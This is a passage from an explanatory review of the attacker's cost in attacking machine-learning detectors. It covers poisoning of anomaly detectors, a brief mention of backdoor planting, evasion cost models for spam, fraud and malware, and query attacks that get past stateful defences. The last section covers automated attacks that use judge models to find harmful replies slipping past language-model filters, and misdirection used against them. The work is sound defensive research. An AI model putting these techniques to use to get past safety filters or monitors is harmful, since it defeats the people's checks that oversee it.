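The proof also assumes that the attacker's share stays constant, that harmless points are independent of one another, and that their distribution never changes. It assumes too that the detector accepts every harmless point, wherever the centre has moved, an assumption Kloft and Laskov call "rather artificial". As the centre moves, some harmless points fall outside the boundary and cause false alarms. The detector stops learning from them, so the attacker's share of the data it learns from rises and the centre becomes easier to drag.

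They drop this assumption by adding a safeguard. The operator monitors the false-alarm rate, and if it exceeds a limit α, restores a safe earlier model and temporarily stops the updates. The ceiling then becomes

(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

For a 5% share and a limit of 0.5%, this is 0.058 radii, only slightly above the original 0.053. The new proof assumes that harmless data is spread symmetrically around the centre along the direction of the attack. It still assumes that normal behaviour does not drift, although drift is the reason for retraining. If normal traffic moves towards the attack, harmless points no longer hold the centre in place.

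### A test on real web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested these results on ten days of web requests recorded at Fraunhofer FIRST, a German research institute. They drew 2,950 requests at random from 145,069 and described each by the three-byte sequences it contained. The attacks were 20 real exploits, inputs that make a vulnerable program run harmful code.

The attacker had full control of the new data. The detector stored 250 requests and, for each new one, dropped the most similar old one. Each exploit was accepted after the attacker overwrote between 2% and 35% of the stored requests, so the hardest took fewer than 90 poisoned requests. The centre moved only about half as fast as the formula i/n gives, partly because the researchers had to assemble each poisoned request from pieces of genuine ones. They hid these pieces in a part of the request that web servers ignore.

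The attacks took little effort because the exploits already looked fairly normal. They lay only 0.058 to 0.179 radii beyond the boundary of a detector trained on 1,000 requests. The table applies the formulas for n = 1,000 to these distances and to larger ones.

| Distance beyond the boundary (radii) | Points needed, unlimited memory | Points needed, fixed window | Share of new data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
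| 0.058 (easiest exploit) | 60 | 58 | 5.5% |
| 0.179 (hardest exploit) | 196 | 179 | 15.2% |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 2 | 6,389 | 2,000 | 67% |
| 4 | 53,598 | 4,000 | 80% |

At the distances of real exploits, unlimited memory makes hardly any difference. The exponential effort required of an attacker protects only against attacks that look very unusual, but the most worrying attacks are those that look closer to normal.

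The predicted shares were fairly accurate. For the hardest exploit, the formula predicts that an attacker needs 15.2% of the data. In a simulated attack on the simplest version of the detector, a 14% share failed and a 16% share succeeded.

Kloft and Laskov conclude that generating such a share of a popular site's traffic would probably be too expensive. Whether it is depends on how much time the detector's memory covers. Suppose a site receives a million harmless requests a day and its detector updates after each one with n = 1,000. By the same formulas, an attacker with a 16% share needs about 535 requests over four minutes to get the hardest exploit accepted. If n is 30 million, roughly a month of traffic, the attacker needs about 16 million requests over twelve weeks.

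These numbers apply to one simple kind of detector. Poisoning 1% of the data moves a centroid by at most about 0.01 radii, but Hoffman warns that tampering with 1% of the training samples might be enough to plant a backdoor in other models, which makes them react to one specific input in the way the attacker wants. The dissertation *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* estimates the minimum number of poisoned samples an attack needs against three other common anomaly detectors and checks the estimates on standard test data.

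### Slow poisoning of a network detector

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *ANTIDOTE*, studied a different kind of detector, designed for large networks, using data from Abilene, a US research network with 12 hubs. The detector measures the traffic on every link every five minutes. Traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together, and four patterns account for most of the variation. The detector finds these patterns with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical method, and raises an alarm when too much of the traffic doesn't fit them.

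The attacker plans to flood a victim with traffic along one route through the network. For a week beforehand, they send varying amounts of junk traffic along the same route. PCA selects the patterns with the largest variation, so the detector learns to treat big swings on that route as normal.

Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of the floods. One simulated attacker could see only the link where their traffic entered, and added the most junk when that link was already busy. When this attacker raised the average traffic along the route by 10%, the detector missed 28% of the floods. With 20% more traffic, it did little better than random guessing at any threshold. An earlier short paper, *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008), reported that 4% more traffic was enough to double the misses, and that letting the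 detector use more patterns did not help.

A more patient attacker adds the junk gradually. The detector retrains every week on the previous week's traffic, after removing whatever it flagged. In the 2009 simulations, an attacker who increased the traffic on the route by 5% a week raised the share of missed floods to 50% in three weeks. At 15% a week, the share exceeded 70%. At the slower growth rates, the detector rejected only about 5% of the junk.

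Reaching 50% within a single week took a traffic increase of about 18%. Three weekly increases of 5% compound to about 16%, so the final traffic level is not much lower. The main advantage of going gradually is that each week's traffic looks similar to the week before, but the attack takes longer.

Rubinstein and colleagues tested slow poisoning on artificial traffic whose weekly pattern stayed constant. Six months of real Abilene traffic changed so much that the detector did not work consistently from week to week, even without an attacker. They regard the artificial data as an easy case in which the detector should have succeeded. But the test does not show how much a real operator would notice, since real growth in traffic could hide the attacker's junk traffic and a sudden natural change could undo weeks of poisoning.

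### Replacing averages with medians

ANTIDOTE, the defence that gives the 2009 paper its name, uses robust statistics, which are methods that a small amount of bad data can't change much. For example, adding a payment of $1,000 to the five card payments of $20, $30, $40, $50 and $60 raises their average from $40 to $200, but their median only from $40 to $45. Among measures of spread, the standard deviation rises from about $14 to about $358, but the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance from the median, rises only from $10 to $15.

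PCA finds the directions in which the data has the greatest variance. ANTIDOTE instead finds those with the greatest median absolute deviation, so bursts of junk have less influence on the result. It also sets the alarm threshold from medians, using a distribution that allows for more extreme values than the normal distribution does.

Rubinstein and colleagues report that poisoning raised the share of missed floods much less with ANTIDOTE than with the original detector, and that ANTIDOTE rejected more of the junk. This held for nearly all routes through the network. Without poisoning, ANTIDOTE performed about as well as the original.

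Medians protect a detector only while poisoned data is a minority, because an attacker who supplies more than half of the points can move a median as far as they like. A detector based on medians also responds weakly to a real change that affects a minority of the data, such as a new service that a tenth of customers use.

### Caps, longer memory and delayed updates

Since the attacker's share of the training data limits their influence, a defender can cap how much any one source, such as an internet address, account or customer, contributes. If each address may supply at most 0.1% of the data, an attacker who needs 5.5% has to control at least 55 addresses. Sending more traffic from one machine no longer helps, so the cost of the attack depends on the price of fake accounts and addresses. But a company whose thousands of employees share one address will also have little influence on the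 model, so its ordinary traffic may keep causing false alarms.

The same problem arises between organisations. Hoffman describes detectors that combine updates from many customers' networks into one shared model. An attacker who breaks into some of those networks can poison the shared model and so expose the others. Security companies pool samples of malicious software in the VirusTotal database, and Hoffman cites a report that somebody uploaded altered ransomware there, possibly to poison it. Capping each contributor's influence would limit the damage, as long as the attacker can't pose as many contributors.

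Lengthening the memory proportionally increases the effort an attack takes, but it slows the response to real changes by the same factor. Suppose normal behaviour suddenly shifts by half a radius. A detector that moves 1/n of the way towards each new point needs about 0.7n points to cover half of that shift, which is about 700 points for n = 1,000 and 7,000 for n = 10,000. A detector with unlimited memory adapts far more slowly. If it has one year of data, it needs nine more years at the same traffic level to cover 90% of the shift.

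An operator can also delay updates. Kloft and Laskov suggest storing new data for, say, 24 hours, measuring the false-alarm rate before the detector learns from the data, and stopping learning if the rate exceeds a limit. In their web test, a limit of 0.5% was loose enough not to interrupt normal operation. A tighter limit could leave learning switched off almost permanently, while a looser one could let an attack through unnoticed. The operator needs a large sample of traffic known to be harmless, because 0.5% of the 500 requests they used for this measurement is only two or three. An attacker could also deliberately cause false alarms to stop the updates and make the detector go out of date.

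A delay of one day does little against an attacker who works over weeks. Comparing each new model with one from several months earlier would show the accumulated change, but someone then has to decide whether an attack or ordinary growth caused it. Human reviewers can hold back the update until they find a cause, such as a new customer or product. This takes time, and much of the appeal of automated defences is that they can respond without close supervision.

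Hoffman's report describes this as a basic conflict in cyber defence. The developer of an antivirus system can supervise its learning and harden it against deception, but both make it worse at recognising new malicious software. Hoffman gives no figure for this loss. For the centroid detector, at least, the tradeoff is direct, because the same 1/n determines how fast the detector adapts to its users and how fast an attacker can shift it.

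Hoffman recommends using several different systems, so that one can catch what another misses. For example, an operator could run a detector that updates slowly alongside one that updates quickly, and investigate alarms from either. The attacker would then have to poison both, which would take as much effort as poisoning the slow one. But whenever normal behaviour really changed, the slow detector would raise false alarms until it caught up.

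## What does it cost to disguise an attack so that the detector passes it?

An attacker who can't influence what a detector learns can still disguise the attack, which is called evasion. Changing a feature that the detector measures takes resources such as time or money, and some features can't be changed at all. The attacker looks for the set of changes that gets the attack through with the fewest resources.

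### The price of a word

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models this cost for spam. Its filter, naive Bayes, gives each word a weight based on how much more often it appears in spam than in legitimate mail, and blocks a message if its weights add up to more than a threshold. Each word change has a cost, and the cost of a disguise is the sum of these. The spammer finds the lowest-cost disguise that passes the filter and uses it only if it costs less than a delivered message is worth.

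Suppose a spam message scores 5 points above the detector's threshold, and each innocent word the spammer adds lowers the score by 2 points and costs 1 unit. Three words are enough to get the message past the detector. If delivery is worth 20 units, the spammer adds the words and sends the message. A message that scores 50 points above the threshold would need 25 words, which cost more than delivery is worth, so the spammer doesn't send it.

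Dalvi and colleagues tested the model on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages. Once the simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, the filter missed all 481.

They then built a filter that accounts for the prices. For each incoming message, it works out which spam messages a spammer would most cheaply have disguised as this one, and counts their probabilities as evidence for blocking it. Spam with just enough innocent words to pass the old filter now looks suspicious. The new filter missed only 93 of the disguised messages and blocked no legitimate mail.

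However, the simulated spammer was still trying to fool the old filter. The new filter assumes that spammers disguise every message worth disguising, so its formula would let the same messages through undisguised. When Dalvi and colleagues let the two sides take turns, neither settled on a fixed strategy. The same innocent words went in and out of use, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels. In a Stackelberg game, the defender instead chooses a filter by anticipating how the spammer will respond to it.

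The model also assumes that each side knows the other's costs and that the spammer knows the filter exactly. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, call perfect knowledge unrealistic and study how an attacker could learn about a filter by testing it. They keep the idea of costs but simplify it to a fixed cost per unit of change for each feature.

### Why researchers switched to distance

Research on evasion then moved largely to images. Putting a price on each change seemed unnecessary there, because all the features of an image are pixels and researchers wanted to know whether a change too small for a person to see could fool a classifier. They therefore limited the attacker's changes using a mathematical distance, such as the largest change to any pixel.

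*Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2023) argues that judging an attacker's changes by whether they are too small to notice makes little sense for payments or loan applications. Nobody can say whether a switch from an Android phone to an iPhone is too small to notice, and a thief cares about what the switch costs instead.

Distance can also be a very poor measure of an attacker's costs. In one model of loan fraud, an applicant can pay $10,000 to halve the gap between a credit score and the maximum of 1. Raising the score from 0.5 to 0.75 then costs as much as raising it from 0.9 to 0.95, although the first change is five times as large.

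### A fixed budget or a profit

Kireev and colleagues write c(x, x′) for the cost of turning an attack x into a disguised version x′, and g(x) for the attacker's gain if the attack succeeds. The attacker's utility, or profit, is g(x) − c(x, x′). They distinguish two kinds of attacker. A cost-bounded attacker will spend up to a fixed budget ε on disguising each attack. A utility-bounded attacker wants a profit of at least τ, so will spend up to g(x) − τ, which grows with the value of the attack.

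For card fraud, the attacker could change three features, at an estimated price of $0.10 for the type of device, $0.20 for the email domain and $20 for the type of payment card. Suppose a detector gives a fraudulent payment a score of 0.80 and blocks anything above 0.50. Changing the device lowers the score by 0.05, changing the email domain by 0.15 and changing the card by 0.35. The two cheaper changes together lower the score only to 0.60, but changing the card alone lowers it to 0.45, so the cheapest disguise costs $20.

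| | $15 payment | $500 payment |
|---|---|---|
| Profit after a $20 disguise | −$5 | $480 |
| Attacker with a $10 budget | Cannot afford it | Cannot afford it |
| Attacker with a $30 budget | Attacks at a loss | Attacks |
| Attacker who wants any profit | Does not attack | Attacks |

If the detector relied more on the email domain and less on the card, so that the two cheap changes were enough to evade it, the disguise would cost $0.30 and both payments would be worth attacking. The cost of evasion therefore depends on the detector's weights as well as the price of each change.

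Finding the cheapest disguise can take a long time when there are many features. Kireev and colleagues use a shortcut in which the attacker repeatedly buys the change that shifts the score most per dollar. In the example, the attacker would buy the email domain, then the device, then the card, for a total of $20.30, when the cheapest disguise costs $20. In their tests, the shortcut's disguises cost 1.8 times the minimum on average, but at least half of them cost only the minimum.

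Researchers still commonly use distance to measure attacks. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, agree that measures designed for images do not suit tables of data. But in their own testing tool, they still judge how realistic an attack is by whether the altered record is valid and how far it is from the original. Replacing one category with another always counts as a distance of 2, so a new device and a new payment card count the same, though Kireev and colleagues price the card at 200 times as much as the device. Zeng and colleagues also limit their attacks by distance and leave limits based on money to future work.

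### What the attacks earned

Kireev and colleagues tested their attacks on three datasets: about 600,000 online payments, more than 3,400 Twitter accounts belonging to people or bots, and 300,000 home loan applications. They measured the attacker's gain as the transaction amount for payments, the number of followers for bots, and the amount borrowed for loans.

On the payments, 45% of the attacks succeeded with a $10 budget and 57% with a $30 budget, averaged over three types of undefended model. A $10 budget doesn't cover a new card, so the attacks that succeeded with it used changes costing at most $0.30. With no limit, the reported rate was 68%. The rise from 57% is puzzling, because all three changes together cost $20.30, which a $30 budget already covers. Wider versions of the same search reached only about 56% with no limit.

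For the bots, about 80% of attacks succeeded with a budget of $1,000 per account, but only 22% did when the attacker insisted on at least breaking even. Most of the disguises worked but cost more than the account was worth. The 80% figure alone would make the detector look much weaker against a profit-seeking attacker than it was.

Successful attacks on the payments made an average profit of about $10 to $125, depending on the model. The highest figure was for a neural network, which the attacker could fool almost every time. These estimates are probably too high, since they count the whole payment as gain and only the three changes as costs. A thief who has to resell the goods gets less than the full price.

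### Training against priced attacks

A common way to harden a model is adversarial training, in which developers generate attacks during training and teach the model to classify them correctly. Kireev and colleagues generate the most damaging attack that a given budget allows. An exact search would take thousands of runs of the model for every example, so they speed it up considerably by letting the simulated attacker buy fractions of a change, such as half a new device for half the price. This slightly overstates what the attacker can do, because it allows these fractional changes as well as every real disguise within the budget.

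When the attacker had a fixed budget, the training prevented it from making a profit unless it spent more than the defender had assumed. To defend against a profit-seeker, the researchers gave each training example its own budget, g(x) − τ, which concentrates the protection on the most valuable attacks. With this training, the attacker succeeded on the payments only if it would accept a smaller profit than the τ used in training. On the loans, even a very loose setting of τ = $1 million reduced the attack's success rate by 40% without making the model less accurate.

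The defence can fail if the defender underestimates the attacker's budget. When the defender trained for a budget of $10 and the attacker had $1,000, the attacker again made a high profit. Only the loan experiments used budgets that large, and their price list suggests why the defence failed. An applicant with $10 can change the time of the application or a phone number, while one with $1,000 can also temporarily change official records or use a forged document, which the model was not trained to resist.

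The defender can also misjudge what the attacker wants. On the loan data, training against a fixed budget hardly helped against a profit-seeker, and one model trained this way let the attacker profit more than the undefended model did. A single budget for all applications is too low for the largest loans, where an attacker can afford to spend the most. Training against profit-seekers improved robustness to both profit-seeking and fixed-budget attackers. Kireev and colleagues therefore recommend it when the defender doesn't know which kind to expect, though fixed-budget training did better against attackers with small budgets.

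In these tests, the attacker could not change the value of the attack. When the attacker could raise the payment amount at a cost of $1 per extra dollar, the models trained against profit-seeking attackers still did better than undefended ones, but stricter training no longer reliably reduced the number of successful attacks.

Kireev and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it relies on such estimates. The defender needs to estimate the attacker's aim, prices and budget, and the value of each attack. The estimates need not be exact, because a model that withstands attacks at low prices also withstands them at higher ones. But prices can fall after training. Once someone has written a program to disguise the device, they can use it for thousands of payments, so the price per attack may soon be far below $0.10.

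### Using only what the attacker cannot change

The defender can avoid estimating prices by ignoring every feature that the attacker can change. Evasion is then impossible as long as the attacker stays within the assumed limits. Kireev and colleagues measured how much accuracy the detector loses this way.

| Data | All features | Only unchangeable features | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online payments | 0.755 | 0.685 | 0.500 |
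| Twitter bots | 0.775 | 0.773 | 0.566 |
| Home loans | 0.680 | 0.556 | 0.501 |

For the bots, the loss is so small that the researchers did not train a more complicated defence, since it could hardly do better. The payment model loses about a quarter of its advantage over guessing, and the loan model about two thirds. A more complicated defence is worth using only if it is more accurate than this simple one. The payment model trained for a $30 budget was no more accurate, which is unsurprising because an attacker with $30 can afford every change on the list.

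In 2026, Zeng and colleagues found a similar difference between datasets. They first let an attack change any field as long as the record stayed valid, then restricted it to the fields a real attacker could alter. On online payments, the average number of successful forgeries fell from 93.7 to 4.3. On loan applications, it rose from 2,071 to the 2,832 mentioned earlier, probably because the restriction also kept the attack from spending attempts on invalid records. The loan model relied heavily on fields that applicants fill in themselves, such as income and the purpose of the loan. They conclude that what matters is how much the features that predict fraud overlap with those an attacker can change.

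The 4.3 is less reassuring than it looks next to the 45% success rate that Kireev and colleagues found on the same collection of payments, because the two attacks had different limits. Zeng and colleagues allowed each number in a record to move by at most 0.1. Their detector stores a category as a row of zeros with a single 1, so switching to another category takes a change of 1 in two places. The limit therefore ruled out the cheapest attacks, such as changing the device for $0.10 or the email domain for $0.20.

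In the same tests, adversarial training was the best defence for the neural network on all three datasets with realistic rules. Zeng and colleagues score a model by how well it ranks the rare bad cases above the good ones, with 1 as a perfect score. Under attack, adversarial training raised the score on the loan data from 0.105 to 0.316, about the level of the undefended model without an attack. On the payment data, it raised the score only from 0.412 to 0.453. Trimming extreme values from the input gave no reliable benefit.

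Removing features can also backfire when an attacker can replace one feature with another, as Li and Vorobeychik point out in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*. For example, if a filter has learned to watch for "cheap" but has dropped "inexpensive" to save space, a spammer can more easily get past it by using "inexpensive" instead.

### Decision trees with a price list

Many fraud and malware detectors use decision trees, which sort cases through a series of questions, such as whether a link passes through more than three servers. In *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) choose these questions by taking into account what it costs an attacker to change each feature. An expert rates the cost of raising and of lowering each feature as negligible, low, medium or high. These two costs often differ. For example, it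 is easy to add an unused software library to a malicious program but hard to remove one that the program needs.

The training method assumes that an attacker can move a feature further if it is easier to change. For every possible question, it finds the training examples an attacker could push across the dividing line and assumes they end up wherever they do most harm. It then picks the question that works best in this worst case. In one illustration, the usual dividing line sorts all six examples correctly, but an attacker can push two of them across it. Another line gets one example wrong even without an attack, but the attacker can't push any of the others across it, so it still sorts five correctly under attack.

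Chen and colleagues tested the method on spam links posted on Twitter, using 25 features. Spammers could easily add hashtags, but features tied to the specialised servers that host the harmful pages were expensive to change, because spammers reuse these servers to save money. The table shows the lowest total cost of evading each model, as a multiple of the cost for an ordinary model.

| Training | Evasion cost | False alarms | Accuracy |
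|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 0.89% | 99.38% |
| With prices, smaller changes | 9.9 | 2.05% | 98.24% |
| With prices, larger changes | 10.6 | 4.09% | 96.54% |
| Same distance for all features, smallest | 8.0 | 5.49% | 96.59% |
| Same distance for all features, largest | 15.6 | 11.96% | 91.89% |

Chen and colleagues highlight the figure of 10.6, but the model above it in the table looks like the better choice. Its evasion cost is almost as high, and on a million harmless links it would raise about 20,500 false alarms, compared with 40,900 for the highlighted model and 8,900 for the ordinary one. Training without prices can push the evasion cost higher, but then almost one harmless link in eight sets off an alarm. Training for even larger changes did not help either. In the same group as the two price-aware models, the model trained for the largest changes had an evasion cost of only 3.4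 and a false-alarm rate of 9.6%.

The costs in the table are weighted changes on a scale from 0 to 1, not dollars, so a tenfold increase does not mean that a spammer would spend ten times as much. A medium-cost change counts four times as much as a negligible-cost one, and the simulated attacker never makes a high-cost change.

### Malware that still has to work

Disguising an attack can also stop it from working. Chen and colleagues give the example of a website that secretly uses visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency. Removing the mining function might fool a detector, but the site would then earn nothing, so in Kireev and colleagues' terms the attacker's gain would fall to zero.

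Researchers who test disguised malware therefore set stricter rules than those for images. *REPLICANT* (2026) lists four conditions: an attacker must be able to make the changes in practice, the program must still do its harm, it must look plausible to a person who inspects it, and the changes must survive any processing before the file reaches the detector.

Many earlier studies did not check the second condition properly. In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) found that many published disguises for malicious Android apps broke the apps. The attacks had seemed more successful than they were because some tests only checked whether an app installed and started. They also showed that an app can be disguised and still work, so this condition makes evasion harder but doesn't prevent it.

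Rullo (2026) notes in *Phantomware* that to confirm a changed program still runs and behaves as before, an attacker usually has to run it in an isolated environment, which takes time and computing power, and that a search may not find a single working disguise. Language models can now write variants of a program, which makes them easier to produce, but the attacker still has to check that they work.

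Generating disguised malware as training data takes defenders the same effort, but they can avoid it. Rullo's method creates artificial examples directly in the numerical form that the detector uses internally, so it never has to build a program that runs. Rullo reports that training on these examples improved the detection of new variants when only a few real samples were available. Attackers can't do the same, because an attack needs a working program.

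### When the attacker writes the text

Attackers have the most freedom when disguising text. A program with a misplaced instruction may crash, but a message with a few extra or different words usually still makes sense. Silva and colleagues describe readability as the main thing an attack on a text classifier has to preserve. This applies to any defence that processes text written by an attacker, from a simple word-counting filter to a large language model that screens emails and documents.

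Dalvi and colleagues also tried a stricter version of their spam experiment, in which the spammer could only replace words with synonyms. The ordinary filter missed 408 of the 481 messages, fewer than when the spammer could add any word. But the filter that knew the spammer's penalty for each change missed 164, up from 93. Requiring the spammer to keep the meaning made a disguise harder for the spammer to find, but also harder for the better filter to recognise.

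A defender can rely less on a message's wording and more on its other features. Chen and colleagues took their features from earlier work that avoided the words of a tweet, because spammers can easily change them, and looked at the servers behind the links. A new domain name costs a spammer less than a new server, so a filter gains more from features of the server. This does not help when a message has no link and comes from an ordinary account, for example when a fraudster writes to a company's accounts department from a free email address. The filter may then have to rely mostly on the wording, and the attacker's main remaining burden is the number of trials needed to find a version that passes.

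## How much does it cost to find a detector's blind spots by trial and error?

A fraudster who writes to an accounts department rarely knows how the filter weighs each word. Finding out takes trial messages, which add to the cost of the attack. In 2005, Lowd and Meek asked how many queries an attacker needs to find a disguise that passes the detector and costs little more than the cheapest one that would. This takes much less information than reconstructing the whole detector. Their attacker knows which features the detector measures and what it costs to change each one, and starts with one input that passes and one that doesn't. The attacker can submit any input but learns only whether it passes.

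Their main results are for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold, as the naive Bayes spam filter does. If the features vary continuously, the attacker can get as close to the minimum cost as they like, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features.

The proof uses two observations. First, the cheapest disguise changes only the feature that lowers the score most per dollar. Suppose an attack scores 12 points too high, and one feature lowers the score by 3 points per dollar while another lowers it by 4. Changing only the second feature costs $3, and spending any of that money on the first instead would leave the score too high. Second, an attacker can measure the weights with few queries, because each query can halve the range in which the boundary lies. Ten queries narrow a range of $1,000 to about $1.

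Features with only two values, such as whether a word appears, are harder to measure. Lowd and Meek prove that even finding out whether one such feature ever affects the decision is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. But an attacker can manage without knowing this. If every change counts equally, a polynomial number of queries is still enough to find a disguise with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

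In the test, a simulated spammer attacked two linear spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The spammer chose words from a list of 23,000 or from the 1,000 most common.

| Filter | Words to choose from | Median queries | Median words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 | 261,000 | 23 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 | 25,000 | 34 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 | 119,000 | 10 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 | 10,000 | 12 |

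The short list cut the number of queries by about nine tenths, but the spammer had to change more words. No disguised message needed more than 1.5 times the minimum number of word changes, although 16% of the searches against one filter and 28% against the other never got started. The filters did not react to being tested, whereas a real operator might notice thousands of variants of one message.

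### The price of a failed try

Suppose every try has the same chance p of success, regardless of earlier tries. The chance of at least one success within n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each try independently has a 0.5% chance of evading the detector, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 200 tries and over 99% after 1,000. An attacker who keeps trying will almost always succeed eventually, so the defender has to make repeated tries expensive.

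On average, the first success comes after 1/p tries, of which (1 − p)/p fail. If each try costs c and each failure also costs the attacker an identity worth b, such as an account or a card, the expected spending is

c/p + b(1 − p)/p

If each try has a 0.5% chance of success (p) and costs $0.01 (c), and each failure loses the attacker a $2 identity (b), the attacker pays on average $2 for 200 tries and $398 for 199 lost identities, or $400 in total. If failures didn't lose the attacker any identities, the total would be $2. Doubling the price of an identity nearly doubles the $400 total, while raising the price of a try tenfold adds $18.

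The formula overstates the cost for an attacker who learns from failures, because p then rises during the search. An attacker can also reuse a disguise that works. If it works for 1,000 messages before the filter changes, the search costs 40 cents per message.

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr use a similar formula in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023), with a small cost for every query and a much larger one for each query that the detector flags as bad. In the existing search methods they examined, the detector flagged about half or more of the queries. They redesigned these methods to trigger fewer flags, though the new versions make more unflagged queries.

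Against a commercial detector of sexual images, the ordinary search took 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged. The redesigned search took 311 queries, but only 79 were flagged. Facebook temporarily restricts an account after seven violations, so Debenedetti and colleagues estimate that the ordinary search would use up about 25 accounts and the redesigned one about 12. At the prices in the example above, the ordinary search would cost $52 and the redesigned one $27.

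This substitution has limits, since some of the redesigned searches needed hundreds of times as many queries in total. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) objects that stealthy searches can make millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones, and a million queries cost $10,000 at one cent each. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender.

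### Query limits and query memory

The simplest way to slow a search is to limit queries. Debenedetti and colleagues note that Twitter allows 2,400 posts a day. At that rate, a search of 261,000 queries takes 109 days, but one of 10,000 takes just over four days. A much lower limit would restrict honest users who post often, and an attacker with ten accounts can search ten times as fast.

Operators can also suspend an account after a suspicious series of queries. One method, boundary detection, looks for accounts that submit many inputs close to the decision boundary. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) points out that an attacker who is already submitting such inputs is probably close to success.

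Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, instead detect searches by how similar their queries are. A search usually consists of many small variations on one input, so their defence stores each account's past queries and compares every new query with the 50 most similar ones. If the average difference is too small, the operator cancels the account. The researchers set the threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary images, then measured how many accounts an attacker would lose.

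Two standard searches always succeeded eventually, but one used up 288 accounts on average and the other 6,377. The best adaptive attack the researchers found succeeded 76% of the time and needed 97 accounts.

They also calculated the cost of avoiding detection altogether with a single account. If the defence stores the last 10,000 queries, the attacker has to flush them out 97 times, which takes about 970,000 queries. At $1.50 per thousand, that costs roughly $1,500, compared with $20 without the defence. But if new accounts cost $2 each, buying 97 of them and paying for the ordinary queries costs only about $214. The defence raises the attacker's cost only to that of the cheaper route, so the market price of accounts, discussed later, is crucial.

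Spreading a search over many accounts works because a detector that compares each query with the 50 most similar ones from the same account can't flag anything until that account has made 50 queries. *Blacklight* (2020) therefore keeps a single record of queries from all accounts. It rejects any query that resembles an earlier one, whoever sent it. It doesn't ban the sender, so b in the formula falls to zero and the attacker loses only the price of the query.

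Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, tested adaptive attacks on four defences with query memories, including these two. Each rejection or ban reveals something about which queries the defence treats as similar, and the attacks used this information to adjust. Against the three defences that reject queries, the best attacks raised the success rate, which had been almost zero in many tests, to nearly 100%. The additional queries cost from under $1 to about $18 per attack.

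Ordinary searches were enough against the defence by Chen, Carlini and Wagner, which cancels accounts. The newer search methods needed so few queries that attackers used only 2 to 21 accounts. The lowest numbers are for attackers who accept any wrong classification. The 2019 tests set a harder task, in which the attacker had to produce a particular wrong classification, and for that Feng and colleagues needed 18 to 21 accounts. At $2 each, the accounts for one such attack cost about $40, down from $194 four years earlier.

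Making *Blacklight* stricter did not help much. Feng and colleagues raised its similarity threshold until it wrongly rejected 0.9% of ordinary images instead of 0.2%, and every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. Some honest users also send series of similar images, such as stills from a security camera, so a stricter defence may reject their queries too. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives mathematical upper limits on how many attack queries such a defence can detect at a given false-alarm rate.

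### Hiding scores and delaying bans

When a detector returns a score, the attacker can tell after every try whether a change helped, but when it returns only a decision, most small changes have no visible effect. In tests by Feng and colleagues on a collection of small images, one search method took about 900 queries with access to the scores. Chen, Carlini and Wagner used a version without scores on the same collection, and it took an average of 325,200 queries.

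That advantage did not last, because by 2023 a newer method needed only about 1,000 queries without seeing any scores, although it defined the limit on how far an image could change differently. Hiding scores also deprives honest customers of useful information, since they may want to treat borderline cases differently from clear ones.

Delaying a ban makes it harder for the attacker to work out which query caused it. Chen, Carlini and Wagner estimate that an attacker can learn about 5.6 bits from each cancelled account, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If the operator cancels an account only when its number of queries reaches a power of two, this falls to at most 4.4 bits. But the attacker can keep searching until the ban, and might need only half as many accounts. A shorter delay allows fewer extra queries but makes it easier to work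 out which query caused the ban.

### Misleading answers

A defender can also return false information. Soosahabi and Namsani (2026) study this approach in *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems*. They consider language models protected by a defence that screens replies and blocks harmful ones. Automated attacks on these systems send many requests and use a second model, the judge, to pick out the replies that look like successes. Soosahabi and Namsani argue that plain refusals help the search, because a judge can easily recognise and discard them.

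Suppose the defence misses 5% of harmful replies and the judge recognises 97% of those. In the worst case for the defender, where every request would produce a harmful reply if nothing blocked it, each try succeeds with probability 0.05 × 0.97 = 4.85%. After 100 tries, the attacker has a 99% chance of at least one success.

Now suppose the defence answers each detected attack with a harmless reply that looks cooperative, and the judge mistakes 71% of these for successes. Out of 1,000 tries, about 48 produce real successes that the judge recognises and about 675 produce false ones. Only a share s = 6.7% of the apparent successes are real, and further tries don't change that. If the attacker has time to check K of them by hand, the chance of finding a real one is at most

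1 − (1 − s)ᴷ

The attacker's chance of success is 6.7% with one check and 29% with five, however many requests the attacker sends. An attacker who keeps checking will still succeed, after about 15 checks on average. Misdirection therefore replaces automated tries with human ones, which take much more effort.

A stricter judge weakens the effect. Soosahabi and Namsani combined six judges under a strict rule, which cut the share of misleading replies that passed as successes from 71% to 8% but also missed 18% of real successes. The limit then rises to 35% for one check and 88% for five. Their model also excludes attackers who can easily check every result, such as a card thief who soon knows whether a payment went through.

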